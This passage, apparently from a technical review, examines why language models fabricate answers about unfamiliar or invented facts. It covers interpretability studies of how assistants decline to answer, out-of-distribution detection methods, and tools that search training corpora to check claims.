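Chen and colleagues also argue that the internal signal grew during training while expressed doubt stayed flat. The ratio of invented to real perplexity rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the rate of doubt phrases on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8% with no trend. But they tracked the ratio on only three openings per group, so even the final difference could easily be due to chance.

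### The same test in English and Japanese

They repeated the experiment with two older families of base models, GPT-2 and rinna, using 30 openings per group. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 was trained on English web pages, and the rinna models were trained on Japanese web text and Wikipedia. The last two columns give the rate of doubt phrases.

| Model | Parameters | Real | Invented | Real figure, invented deed | Doubt, familiar | Doubt, unfamiliar |
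|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318M | 31.3 | 74.7 | 132.8 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 26.6 | 45.1 | 68.2 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 16.4 | 34.4 | 53.2 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 12.0 | 29.7 | 45.4 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56B | 10.2 | 25.7 | 39.5 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110M | 251.8 | 138.3 | 136.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna Medium | 336M | 122.0 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
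| rinna 1B | 1.3B | 38.9 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The English models followed the Chinese pattern, and the relative gap grew with size. The two smaller Japanese models did not distinguish real from invented history. Their perplexity was higher on the real events, though the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to learn which historical facts go together. But the smallest GPT-2, with only 124 million parameters, did distinguish them, so size can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the Japanese training text contained less history, which seems at least as important.

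No model expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar questions. However, the English and Japanese doubt tests were very small, with 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions in English and five of each in Japanese. They also used different questions from the perplexity tests, so nobody has measured both perplexity and expressed doubt on the same prompts in those two languages.

### How much the perplexity gap reveals

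A large difference between averages can leave a lot of overlap between individual events. Chen and colleagues report an effect size of 1.04 for real against invented events, which means that the two averages are 1.04 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal spread, this would give

AUROC = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(1.04 / 1.414) ≈ 0.77

where d is the effect size and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 30% of each group, or roughly 28 of the 92 real events and 28 of the 92 invented ones. If one question in ten were about an invented event, that cut-off would flag 70 of every 100 invented events, along with 270 of the 900 real ones.

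These figures are approximate, because the spreads were unequal (26.3 for real events and 52.5 for invented ones) and perplexities rarely follow a bell curve. Individual openings still confirm the overlap. An opening about Li Jing's real campaign against the Turks had a perplexity of 27.1, while an invented one, in which a star falls on the Song capital and turns into a giant, had 21.7. In GPT-2 XL, the claim that Napoleon was the first person to send an email had a perplexity of 7.9, while the American colonies' declaration of independence had 9.3.

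Some of the gap may also come from the strangeness of the inventions. Many of the invented openings involve flight, dragons or immortals, and a phrase like "the art of flying" may be improbable after any name. A cleaner test would use mundane inventions, such as an official being appointed to an ordinary post he never held. The gap might be much smaller for these, and they are closer to the questions on which people get fooled.

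Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on the prompt, not the answer. A true and familiar prompt can still lead to a false continuation. GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of only 5.7 on the statement that Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon, but then dated NASA's first space shuttle mission to 1972, nine years too early. Conversely, an oddly worded question may have an answer the model has learned well.

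The doubt measure is also crude. It searches for fixed phrases, so it misses doubt expressed in other words and counts uses unrelated to the model's own ignorance. For example, the English list includes "unknown", which would match a sentence about an unknown soldier.

Chen and colleagues found that text prediction alone did not teach eight base models of up to 1.56 billion parameters to express ignorance. They conclude that models need explicit training to do so, which is a broader claim than their experiments support. They did not post-train any of these models to see what would change. Researchers have studied the effects of post-training by examining the internal computations of finished assistants.

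### How an assistant comes to decline

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small assistant model, declines to answer questions. The researchers traced how features, which are patterns of internal activity, affect one another and the model's output. They matched each feature to a concept by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

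Haiku did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When given the bare phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the format of a conversation, it continued the text like a base model and named pickleball. When asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and declined to answer.

The model declined to answer by default, because features that respond to the conversation format activated a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question was. The name Michael Batkin strengthened this activation through "unknown name" features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for his name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed both the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features and let the model answer "basketball".

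To test this account, the researchers changed the features' activity. Activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a sport more or less at random, including chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty, but activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline that question. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

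A model can fabricate an answer when its "known answer" features respond to a familiar name even though it lacks the relevant fact. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

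This may help explain why models so often invent references, which the singleton result in the previous section could not. A request for a paper by a famous author combines a name the model has seen thousands of times with a title it may not have learned. The familiar name could be enough to stop the model from declining to answer. But the evidence comes from one case in one model, and it doesn't show how many invented references arise this way.

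### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found related signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the base model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an item known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

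They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into a small number of active components from a large dictionary. Each component corresponds to a direction in the space of internal states. They looked for directions that were active at the last token of a name and separated known from unknown items in all four categories. The directions that did this best were in the middle layers. One was active on *12 Angry Men* and another on the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*, and the same pair distinguished the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine".

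Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect behaviour by steering the post-trained model, that is, by adding a multiple of a direction to its internal state as it ran. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and it could make the model decline a question about LeBron James. Adding the known-entity direction made the model decline only slightly less often overall, but in one case it led the model to give August 1, 1994 as the birth date of Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often.

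The dictionary came from the base model, but its directions changed how the assistant declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training reuses a signal created in pretraining. They also found that steering towards "unknown" weakened attention to the name in the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it.

The model was much worse at reporting its ignorance when asked directly. To the question "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, it leaned towards "Yes" even when the item was unknown. Recognising a name also differs from predicting whether an answer will be right. For that, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in Gemma 2B, an older model, which is active on text about undisclosed or undecided matters. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. (The section on estimating doubt from answers and activations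 covers such signals as practical detectors.)

### Replications and failures in 2026

Steering shows that changing a model's internal state can alter its behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on the same signal. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the smaller Gemma 2 model relies on the directions Ferrando and colleagues had identified. They reproduced the original results, in which the known-entity and unknown-entity features separated known from unknown items with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.75. Steering also increased the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%, measured on 400 questions about unknown items.

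However, the steering had pushed the unknown-entity feature far beyond any level it reached without intervention. When Che and Li set the feature to a high but natural level, the rate at which the model declined to answer rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The rate rose by 12 points when they set the feature at the same token to the extreme level that steering reaches.

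They also paired questions about known and unknown items and swapped the feature's values between them. The model declined about 28 points more often on the unknown items. Giving a known item its partner's value reproduced about 12% of that difference, an effect not clearly distinguishable from zero. So neither published feature works as a simple switch for declining.

Che and Li got better results with a broader measure of familiarity, the difference between the model's average internal states for known and unknown items. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, giving known items the values of unknown ones reproduced 89% of the natural difference in declining. The reverse swap removed only 7% of it, possibly because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, the first swap reproduced 27% of the difference and the reverse removed 61%. Familiarity seems to affect declining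 in both models, but through a more spread-out process than the first steering results suggested.

A model may also distinguish real things from invented ones internally without declining to answer questions about the invented ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) again studied the smaller Gemma 2 assistant and found that a simple classifier could perfectly separate questions about invented things from questions about real ones using the model's internal state. When they shifted that state along the difference between its averages for the two groups, the model declined less often, not more. However, the invented things had names like Norlandia, so the perfect score has the same weakness as Wagner's result with made-up country names.

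Galeone and colleagues then tried a harder set of questions. Without any intervention, the model declined 40% of the questions with obviously invented names, but only 13% of those with plausible invented names, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" One would expect this difference if declining depended partly on how odd a name looks.

They also compared the assistant with its base model, along a direction that contrasts cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". In the base model, questions about real things were further towards the cautious side than questions about invented things, but post-training reversed this. Despite this internal shift towards cautious wording, the assistant still made up answers to roughly 70% of the questions about invented things in one of their tests.

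Steering was far more effective in a newer and larger model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B questions in Polish about athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the rate at which the model declined to answer about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" reduced that rate from 73% to zero for obscure and invented athletes, and the model then wrote fluent biographies for all of them. Steering equally strongly in random directions never made the model decline and mostly produced garbled text. But Brzezinka used the same 42 athletes per group to find the direction and to test it, and steered the model throughout the answer. Like Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, this shows that the direction can control whether the model declines, but not that it normally does.

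Brzezinka also tested assistants from three other families: Bielik and PLLuM, which are adapted to Polish, and Alibaba's Qwen3. A classifier that read their internal states before they answered could separate real from invented people and places with an AUROC of at least 0.86. A classifier that saw only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so spelling probably accounts for much of this, though not all. None of the three declined even once in 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented people and places. All three had received post-training, so post-training does not by itself lead a model to act on the signal. (Training aimed at declining is the subject of a later section.)

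Declining appeared to be the default in Haiku, but it is not the default in every assistant. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. The model got about two-thirds of the obscure ones wrong and declined none of them. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor as the winner of the 1968 Academy Award. All 147 questions it declined were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions of that kind mention a recent year. The model seems to have declined because of the year, not because of any measure of what it had learned.

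Kazei also searched for a distinct feature specific to fabrication and found none. Fabrication in this model looks like ordinary answering without the fact. Pushing the internal state towards declining made most false answers begin with a phrase typical of declining, but only about a third of them became genuine declines. Forcing the model to begin with those words worked equally well. So the direction may control how an answer starts and have little to do with whether the model has the fact.

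### Real people in events that never happened

These findings suggest why a model might be especially likely to fabricate an answer about an invented event that involves a real person. This is an inference, since none of the experiments isolates that case in an assistant.

The models discussed here process text from left to right, so the internal state at a given word depends only on that word and the ones before it. The questions "Did Li Jing conquer the Turks?" and "Did Li Jing conquer the Arab Empire?" are identical up to and including the name, so the internal state at the name is the same in both. Any feature that recognises Li Jing there will be equally active whether the campaign is real or invented. If the model works like Haiku, this recognition will start to suppress the tendency to decline to answer before the model has processed the invented part.

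The later words can still provide a warning. In Chen and colleagues' base model, real figures with invented deeds had the highest perplexity, so the mismatch did affect the model's predictions. An assistant would then have two conflicting signals, a familiar name and an unlikely combination, and whether it declined to answer would depend on which had more influence. The Karpathy example suggests that the familiar name can outweigh the unlikely combination, at least when nothing else in the question is strange.

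A direct test would be to ask an assistant about three versions of the same invented campaign, one led by a famous general, one by an obscure general and one by a general who never existed. If the inference is right, the model should decline to answer least often when the general is famous.

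## Measuring distance from the training data

The experiments on invented history suggest that a model's internal state carries some information about what is familiar. Researchers working on image classifiers had been trying for years to turn such information into a single number that measures how far an input lies from the training data. In most of this work, AUROC compares inputs rather than answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

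### The softmax baseline

The simplest score is the probability that a classifier gives to its top class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this score on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It requires no extra computation, because the classifier already produces the probability. Using it assumes that the classifier spreads probability across several classes when an input is unfamiliar.

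That assumption held up surprisingly well. A network trained on ten kinds of object usually gave lower top probabilities to photographs of scenes than to its own test images, with an AUROC of 0.95 for telling the two apart. But the probabilities themselves could be far too high. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The AUROC on that test was still 0.90, because the network was even more confident on real digits.

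The baseline did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. For a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 0.80 for words from Twitter but only 0.61 for words from blogs, which are closer to newspaper prose.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the softmax score of a ReLU network, a very common type, must eventually fail as a measure of distance from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are only finitely many combinations of units, so an input moving outwards along a straight line from the origin eventually reaches a region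 where no unit switches on or off again. From there, each logit changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the top two keeps growing and the softmax score approaches 1.

With two classes and a logit gap g, the confidence in the top class is

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

A gap of 0.5 between two logits gives a confidence of 62%. Ten times further out, if the constants are small enough to ignore, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, although there may be no training example anywhere near. In almost every direction, confidence approaches 100% as the distance grows. Temperature scaling only delays this. At T = 2, the gap of 5 becomes 2.5 and confidence falls to 92%, but another tenfold increase in distance raises it to practically 100%.

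An older design, the radial basis function network, does the opposite. Its scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from particular training examples. Far from all of those examples, every class scores about zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues could not give ordinary networks this guarantee, but they reduced the networks' overconfidence by adding noise images to the training set and penalising any confidence on them. This also lowered confidence on some unrelated sets of real images.

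The theorem requires inputs that can move arbitrarily far from the training data. Images don't meet this requirement because pixel values are bounded, as the paper acknowledges. Prompts don't meet it either, since they consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and most language models also rescale their final internal state before computing logits. So the theorem doesn't predict how a chatbot will treat an odd question. The reason for the failure still carries over, because softmax confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between classes, and that distance can be large for an input unlike anything in training.

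### Mahalanobis distance

If distance from the boundary is the wrong quantity, one can try to measure distance from the data directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a network's features, meaning the list of numbers h(x) that a late layer computes for an input x. Their method has three steps:

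1. Run the training examples through the network and average the features for each class c. This gives a centre μ_c.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies around the class centres and which features vary together.
3. For a new input, find the nearest centre, measuring in units of that normal variation.

The resulting score is

D(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

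Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input 10 units from the centre along the first feature has a D of (10/10)² = 1, which is unremarkable. An input 10 units from the centre along the second has a D of (10/1)² = 100, even though its ordinary distance from the centre is the same.

The method needs one pass over the training set and no retraining. It uses a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of features (four million entries for 2,000 features). It assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by showing that such clouds would lead to exactly the softmax formula, but that doesn't prove that a trained network's features form such clouds.

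"A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks" (Lee et al., 2018) tested a 34-layer network, trained on the small photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of the familiar photographs, softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers (AUROC 0.90) and Mahalanobis distance detected 55% (AUROC 0.94). Mahalanobis distance detected 96% (AUROC 0.99) after two additions, which were nudging each image slightly towards its nearest class before measuring and combining distances from several layers. Much of the improvement therefore came from the additions. Combining the layers requires fitting a weight for each one on held-out examples.

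### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks, five by default, on the same data and averaged their probabilities. Each network had a different random starting point and was trained on the examples in a different order. The networks should agree where the training data determined the answer and differ elsewhere.

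Disagreement separates epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity, at least in principle. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

If two networks classifying a picture as cat or dog both give 50% to each, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction. The disagreement is the difference between these entropies, which is zero here because the picture is ambiguous. If one network gives 99% to cat and the other gives 99% to dog, the average is still 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits are disagreement, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

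The method requires training and running five networks instead of one. For a large language model, this would multiply the developer's biggest expense. The method also assumes that networks with different starting points will make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones because they learned from the same examples.

Bayesian neural networks apply the same idea using a probability distribution over one network's parameters. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, proposes a version that varies the parameters only in directions that leave the predictions on the training data unchanged, to a first approximation. If the prediction for a new input changes anyway, the training data did not determine it. According to the thesis, the method achieves leading results on calibration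 and detection for large models, but the trade-off between computation and quality still keeps Bayesian methods from wide use.

### Output layers that respond to distance

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, wanted similar quality from one network. They began by asking what a classifier should do if nothing is known about how unfamiliar inputs get their labels. To limit the worst case, the best prediction is a mixture:

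P(label) = P(familiar) × model's probability + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K

where K is the number of labels. If a model gives 96% to one of four labels but the input has only a 25% chance of being familiar, the right confidence is 0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.25, or 43%. A network therefore needs some measure of how familiar its input is, which an ordinary output layer doesn't provide.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) changes two parts of the network. The new output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, which compares the input's features with those of the training examples. Its uncertainty is low near them and approaches a fixed maximum far from all of them. This is useful only if the earlier layers keep different inputs apart, and classifier training doesn't require them to preserve differences that don't affect the label. So SNGP also limits how strongly each layer can transform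 its input. If each of the n residual blocks adds a change that stretches distances by at most a factor α below 1, then the distance between two inputs stays between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ times its original value.

That guarantee is loose: with ten blocks and α = 0.5, it allows the distance between two inputs to shrink by a factor of about a thousand or grow by a factor of 58. So experiments have to test whether the distances are meaningful.

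One of these is close to the problem of declining. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to sort requests to a digital assistant among 150 services, then mixed in requests that fit none of them:

| Version | AUROC | ECE | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.897 | 0.024 | 10.4 ms |
| Limited layers only | 0.922 | 0.037 | 17.4 ms |
| Gaussian process only | 0.941 | 0.075 | 18.9 ms |
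| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 | 0.014 | 17.4 ms |

An ensemble of ten BERTs had about the same calibration error, 0.013, but took 84.5 ms. SNGP takes little compute to run, but developers have to build it in before training and can't add it to a finished model as they can with Mahalanobis distance. A follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), still recommends using the older kind of confidence, distance from the decision boundary, together with distance from the data.

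### When foreign data looks more typical

Generative models can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, even though they seem to offer a more direct solution. They learn the probability of the inputs themselves, so a low probability should indicate an unfamiliar input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits it needed to encode each of the 3,072 values in an image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images took an average of 3.464 bits per value. Images of house numbers, which were unlike any in the training set, took only 2.389, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image.

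The same thing happened with other pairs of image sets and other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. In the reverse case, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood, as one would hope.

A biased coin shows how this is possible. If heads comes up 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It takes 0.74 bits per toss to encode, compared with 0.97 for an ordinary sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet anyone who saw 100 heads would conclude they came from a different coin, because ordinary sequences are individually less likely but vastly more numerous. Images of house numbers vary less from pixel to pixel than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they fall nearer the middle of the model's distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues derived this for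 a simplified version of Glow, in which the gap in likelihood depends on the averages and variances of the two sets of images and on the curvature of the model's likelihood.

Perplexity is a likelihood measure too, so a low value can't certify that a text is familiar, still less that it is true. (Some of the invented history in the previous section had lower perplexity than real events.)

### Detectors that answer another question

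By 2025 researchers had many such methods, which did well on many benchmarks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is misconceived. Softmax methods test whether the classifier gives similar probabilities to several labels, and distance methods test whether the features are unusual. Neither tests whether the input comes from a different source, and the paper gives cases where testing for that would give a different result.

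One network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training did not require it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537. A better distance formula would not have helped much, because the network had discarded the relevant information.

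Sometimes a network's features contain the information needed to detect foreign inputs, but the detector doesn't use it effectively. Li and colleagues studied networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They computed Mahalanobis distance using only the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular set of foreign images, which raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But choosing these combinations required examples of the foreign images, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

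The methods meant to fix softmax and distance scores also have problems. Disagreement between networks shrinks as they get more training data of the same kind, even though new kinds of images remain just as unfamiliar. Training a network to be uncertain about sample outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by over 10%. Larger models trained on more varied data improve, but only slowly. Even with a very large image model, a classifier trained on examples of both groups could not fully separate ImageNet from a similar set of new classes.

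Generative models fail for a reason that Bayes' rule makes plain. The chance that an input x is foreign depends on the ratio

P(x | foreign source) / P(x | training source)

and a model of the training data supplies only the bottom half. Without some idea of what the alternatives look like, its value says little. In one test the detector got steadily better as the researchers made their model of the familiar data worse.

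The argument is persuasive for classifiers with a few fixed labels. It is less decisive for language models, since training a network to predict every next word encourages it to keep far more information than training it to tell cats from trucks. The paper's one language test is also debatable. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was as confident on sentence pairs from two other datasets as on pairs from its own, so at the usual cut-off the detectors missed more than 90% of the outside pairs. But one of those datasets, SNLI, has the same task and labels as the training data. If the model can do the task, treating those pairs as familiar is arguably the right result. Li and colleagues also warn that developers often want a model to cope with a change rather than flag it.

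### Distance inside a language model

Mahalanobis distance carries over to language models with little change. There are no classes, so a single centre replaces the class centres, as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Choosing that centre is harder because the training text runs to trillions of tokens and is usually secret, so researchers use a small reference set instead. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) averages the internal states over the answer's tokens and fits a separate centre for each benchmark, using that benchmark's training questions. A large distance then means that an answer is unlike those for the other questions in the benchmark, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model never learned the fact. The paper therefore treats these scores as signals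 of familiarity, not of confidence in the answer.

It also tests a relative version, which subtracts the distance to a second centre fitted on general web text. This brings the score closer to the ratio in Bayes' rule, because text that is rare everywhere no longer counts as unusual for the task in particular.

The most successful recent score of this family mixes distance with other signals. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, follow the internal state through the layers as the model produces each token. They concentrate on the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer where much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be stored, and record three things:

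- how much each block contributes to the state;
- how far the state's direction turns from one step to the next;
- the angle between the state and two reference directions, one averaged over questions the model had answered correctly and the other over questions it had got wrong.

The method computes two Mahalanobis distances for each token's measurements, one to tokens from right answers and one to tokens from wrong answers. It labels the first group in-distribution and the second out-of-distribution based on whether the answers were right, not on anything known about the training text. A small classifier combines the two distances with the token's probability to produce an adjusted probability, and the answer's score is the perplexity calculated from these adjusted probabilities.

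The table gives AUROCs for Google's Gemma-3-4B. AUROC here has its usual meaning, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. SAR is a probability score that gives more weight to the relevant tokens, and ATRMD is a relative Mahalanobis distance averaged over tokens.

| Questions | Perplexity | SAR | ATRMD | Geometry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
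| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQuestions (facts from Wikidata) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Results for two Llama models were similar. Averaged over the six sets, the geometry score reached 0.80 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.77 with Llama 3 8B, against 0.74 and 0.70 for SAR and 0.54 and 0.61 for ATRMD. (Xu and colleagues built a procedure for declining on top of the score, which the section on choosing when to decline describes.)

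Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right, and on three of the six sets with Gemma it was worse than guessing. The geometry score is much better, but it has an advantage over most of the other scores because it is trained on labelled right and wrong answers. For each benchmark, Xu and colleagues used 80% of the questions to build the score and tested it on questions from the same benchmark. They also trained the same kind of classifier on each of the other scores except ATRMD, with mixed results, but each of those classifiers had only a single number as input. They did not compare their score with a classifier trained directly on the internal states, or test it on a benchmark it had not been fitted to. The large gain on TruthfulQA is a reason for caution. Its questions concern familiar myths, so unfamiliarity can't distinguish the wrong answers from the right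 ones, and the score may have picked up patterns specific to that benchmark.

A stronger baseline might also narrow the gap. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined all the information they could get from a model's output. Adding the model's internal states then raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

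### Why distance misses an invented event

Distance should work well on questions that are strange in form or subject, such as requests outside the assistant's 150 services or, probably, a question about Bitcoin put to a model of Classical Chinese. It will probably work poorly on questions about invented events, such as Li Jing's campaign against the Arab Empire, because these questions resemble thousands of real ones. This is an inference, since none of the work described here measured Mahalanobis distance on invented events.

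The previous section described directions in a model's internal state that distinguish known names from unknown ones. Suppose a similar direction exists for real and invented events, that the invented ones lie three standard deviations further along it, and that the two groups are otherwise identical. A classifier using only that direction would have an AUROC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. Mahalanobis distance instead adds up the squared deviations in every direction, without giving this one extra weight. With 2,000 independent directions, the total for real events averages 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 63. The average for invented events is only 9 higher, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, so the AUROC is Φ(0.14/√2), or 0.54.

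Real internal states are less tidy than this, but the example shows how a classifier trained on labelled examples can easily detect a signal that a general measure of distance almost misses. The image experiments by Li, Lu and colleagues fit this, because distance worked much better once examples of the foreign images had helped to choose the features. It would also explain how one research team's classifier, which had examples of both invented and real things, could separate them perfectly in Gemma 2.

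Even a perfect detector of inputs unlike the training data would not help with a question about an obscure person's birthday, because the question may well come from the same distribution as the training text. Distance can also be misleading in the other direction, because a question can be very unlike the training text and still be easy. For example, a model should answer a question about the capital of France even if it is written in rhyming Latin.

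## Checking a claim against the training text

Searching the training text for the names and facts themselves is a more direct check than measuring distance. If the text never mentions an obscure person, the model can hardly have learned that person's birthday from it. This check requires access to the training text and a way to search trillions of tokens quickly.

### Searching trillions of tokens

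A data structure called a suffix array makes the search fast. A program sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that runs from that position to the end. All occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the sorted list. To count them, the program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 43 steps each for five trillion tokens. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of that size. It takes up 7 bytes per token, stays on disk and needs no graphics processors. On one large corpus, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

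Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, shrank the index to 44% of the size of the text by storing only part of the sorted list and recomputing the rest when needed. They used this method to make 46 terabytes of web text searchable. Recomputing slows searches, so counting a short phrase can take 0.4 seconds and a very long one 25 seconds.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows users where a model's words occur in its training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all of their training text (4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model covered). After the model answers, the tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in that text, highlights those that are long or contain rare words, and lists the documents they appear in. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a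 typical answer. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool linked the highlighted words to training documents containing the same phrase, usually with the address of the original web page, so that a user could judge the source.

Liu and colleagues warn that the documents did not necessarily cause the answer, and that users should not treat them as evidence for it. A highlighted phrase may come from an unreliable page or mean something else in context. A statement without a highlight may still be true, because the training text may word the same fact differently. Counting how often names appear together could give a user a more specific reason for doubt. For example, a program could report that the names of a film director and the woman named as his mother never appear near each other in four trillion tokens. The user can look into this,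 unlike a bare confidence of 40%.

### Using counts to decide when to look something up

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use corpus counts to decide when to fetch them:

1. Before the model answers, the program extracts the names in the question and counts how often each occurs in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia using the question and adds three passages to the prompt.
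2. After each sentence of the answer, a small language model extracts the factual claims as triples of subject, relation and object.
3. For each triple, the program counts the stretches of 1,000 tokens in the training text that contain both the subject and the object.
4. If any of these counts is zero, the program searches Wikipedia for the subject and relation, and the model rewrites the sentence with the new passages in its prompt.

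The count excludes the relation because people word relations in many ways ("employed by", "worked at"), while names vary less. The search leaves out the object, so a fabricated name cannot affect the results.

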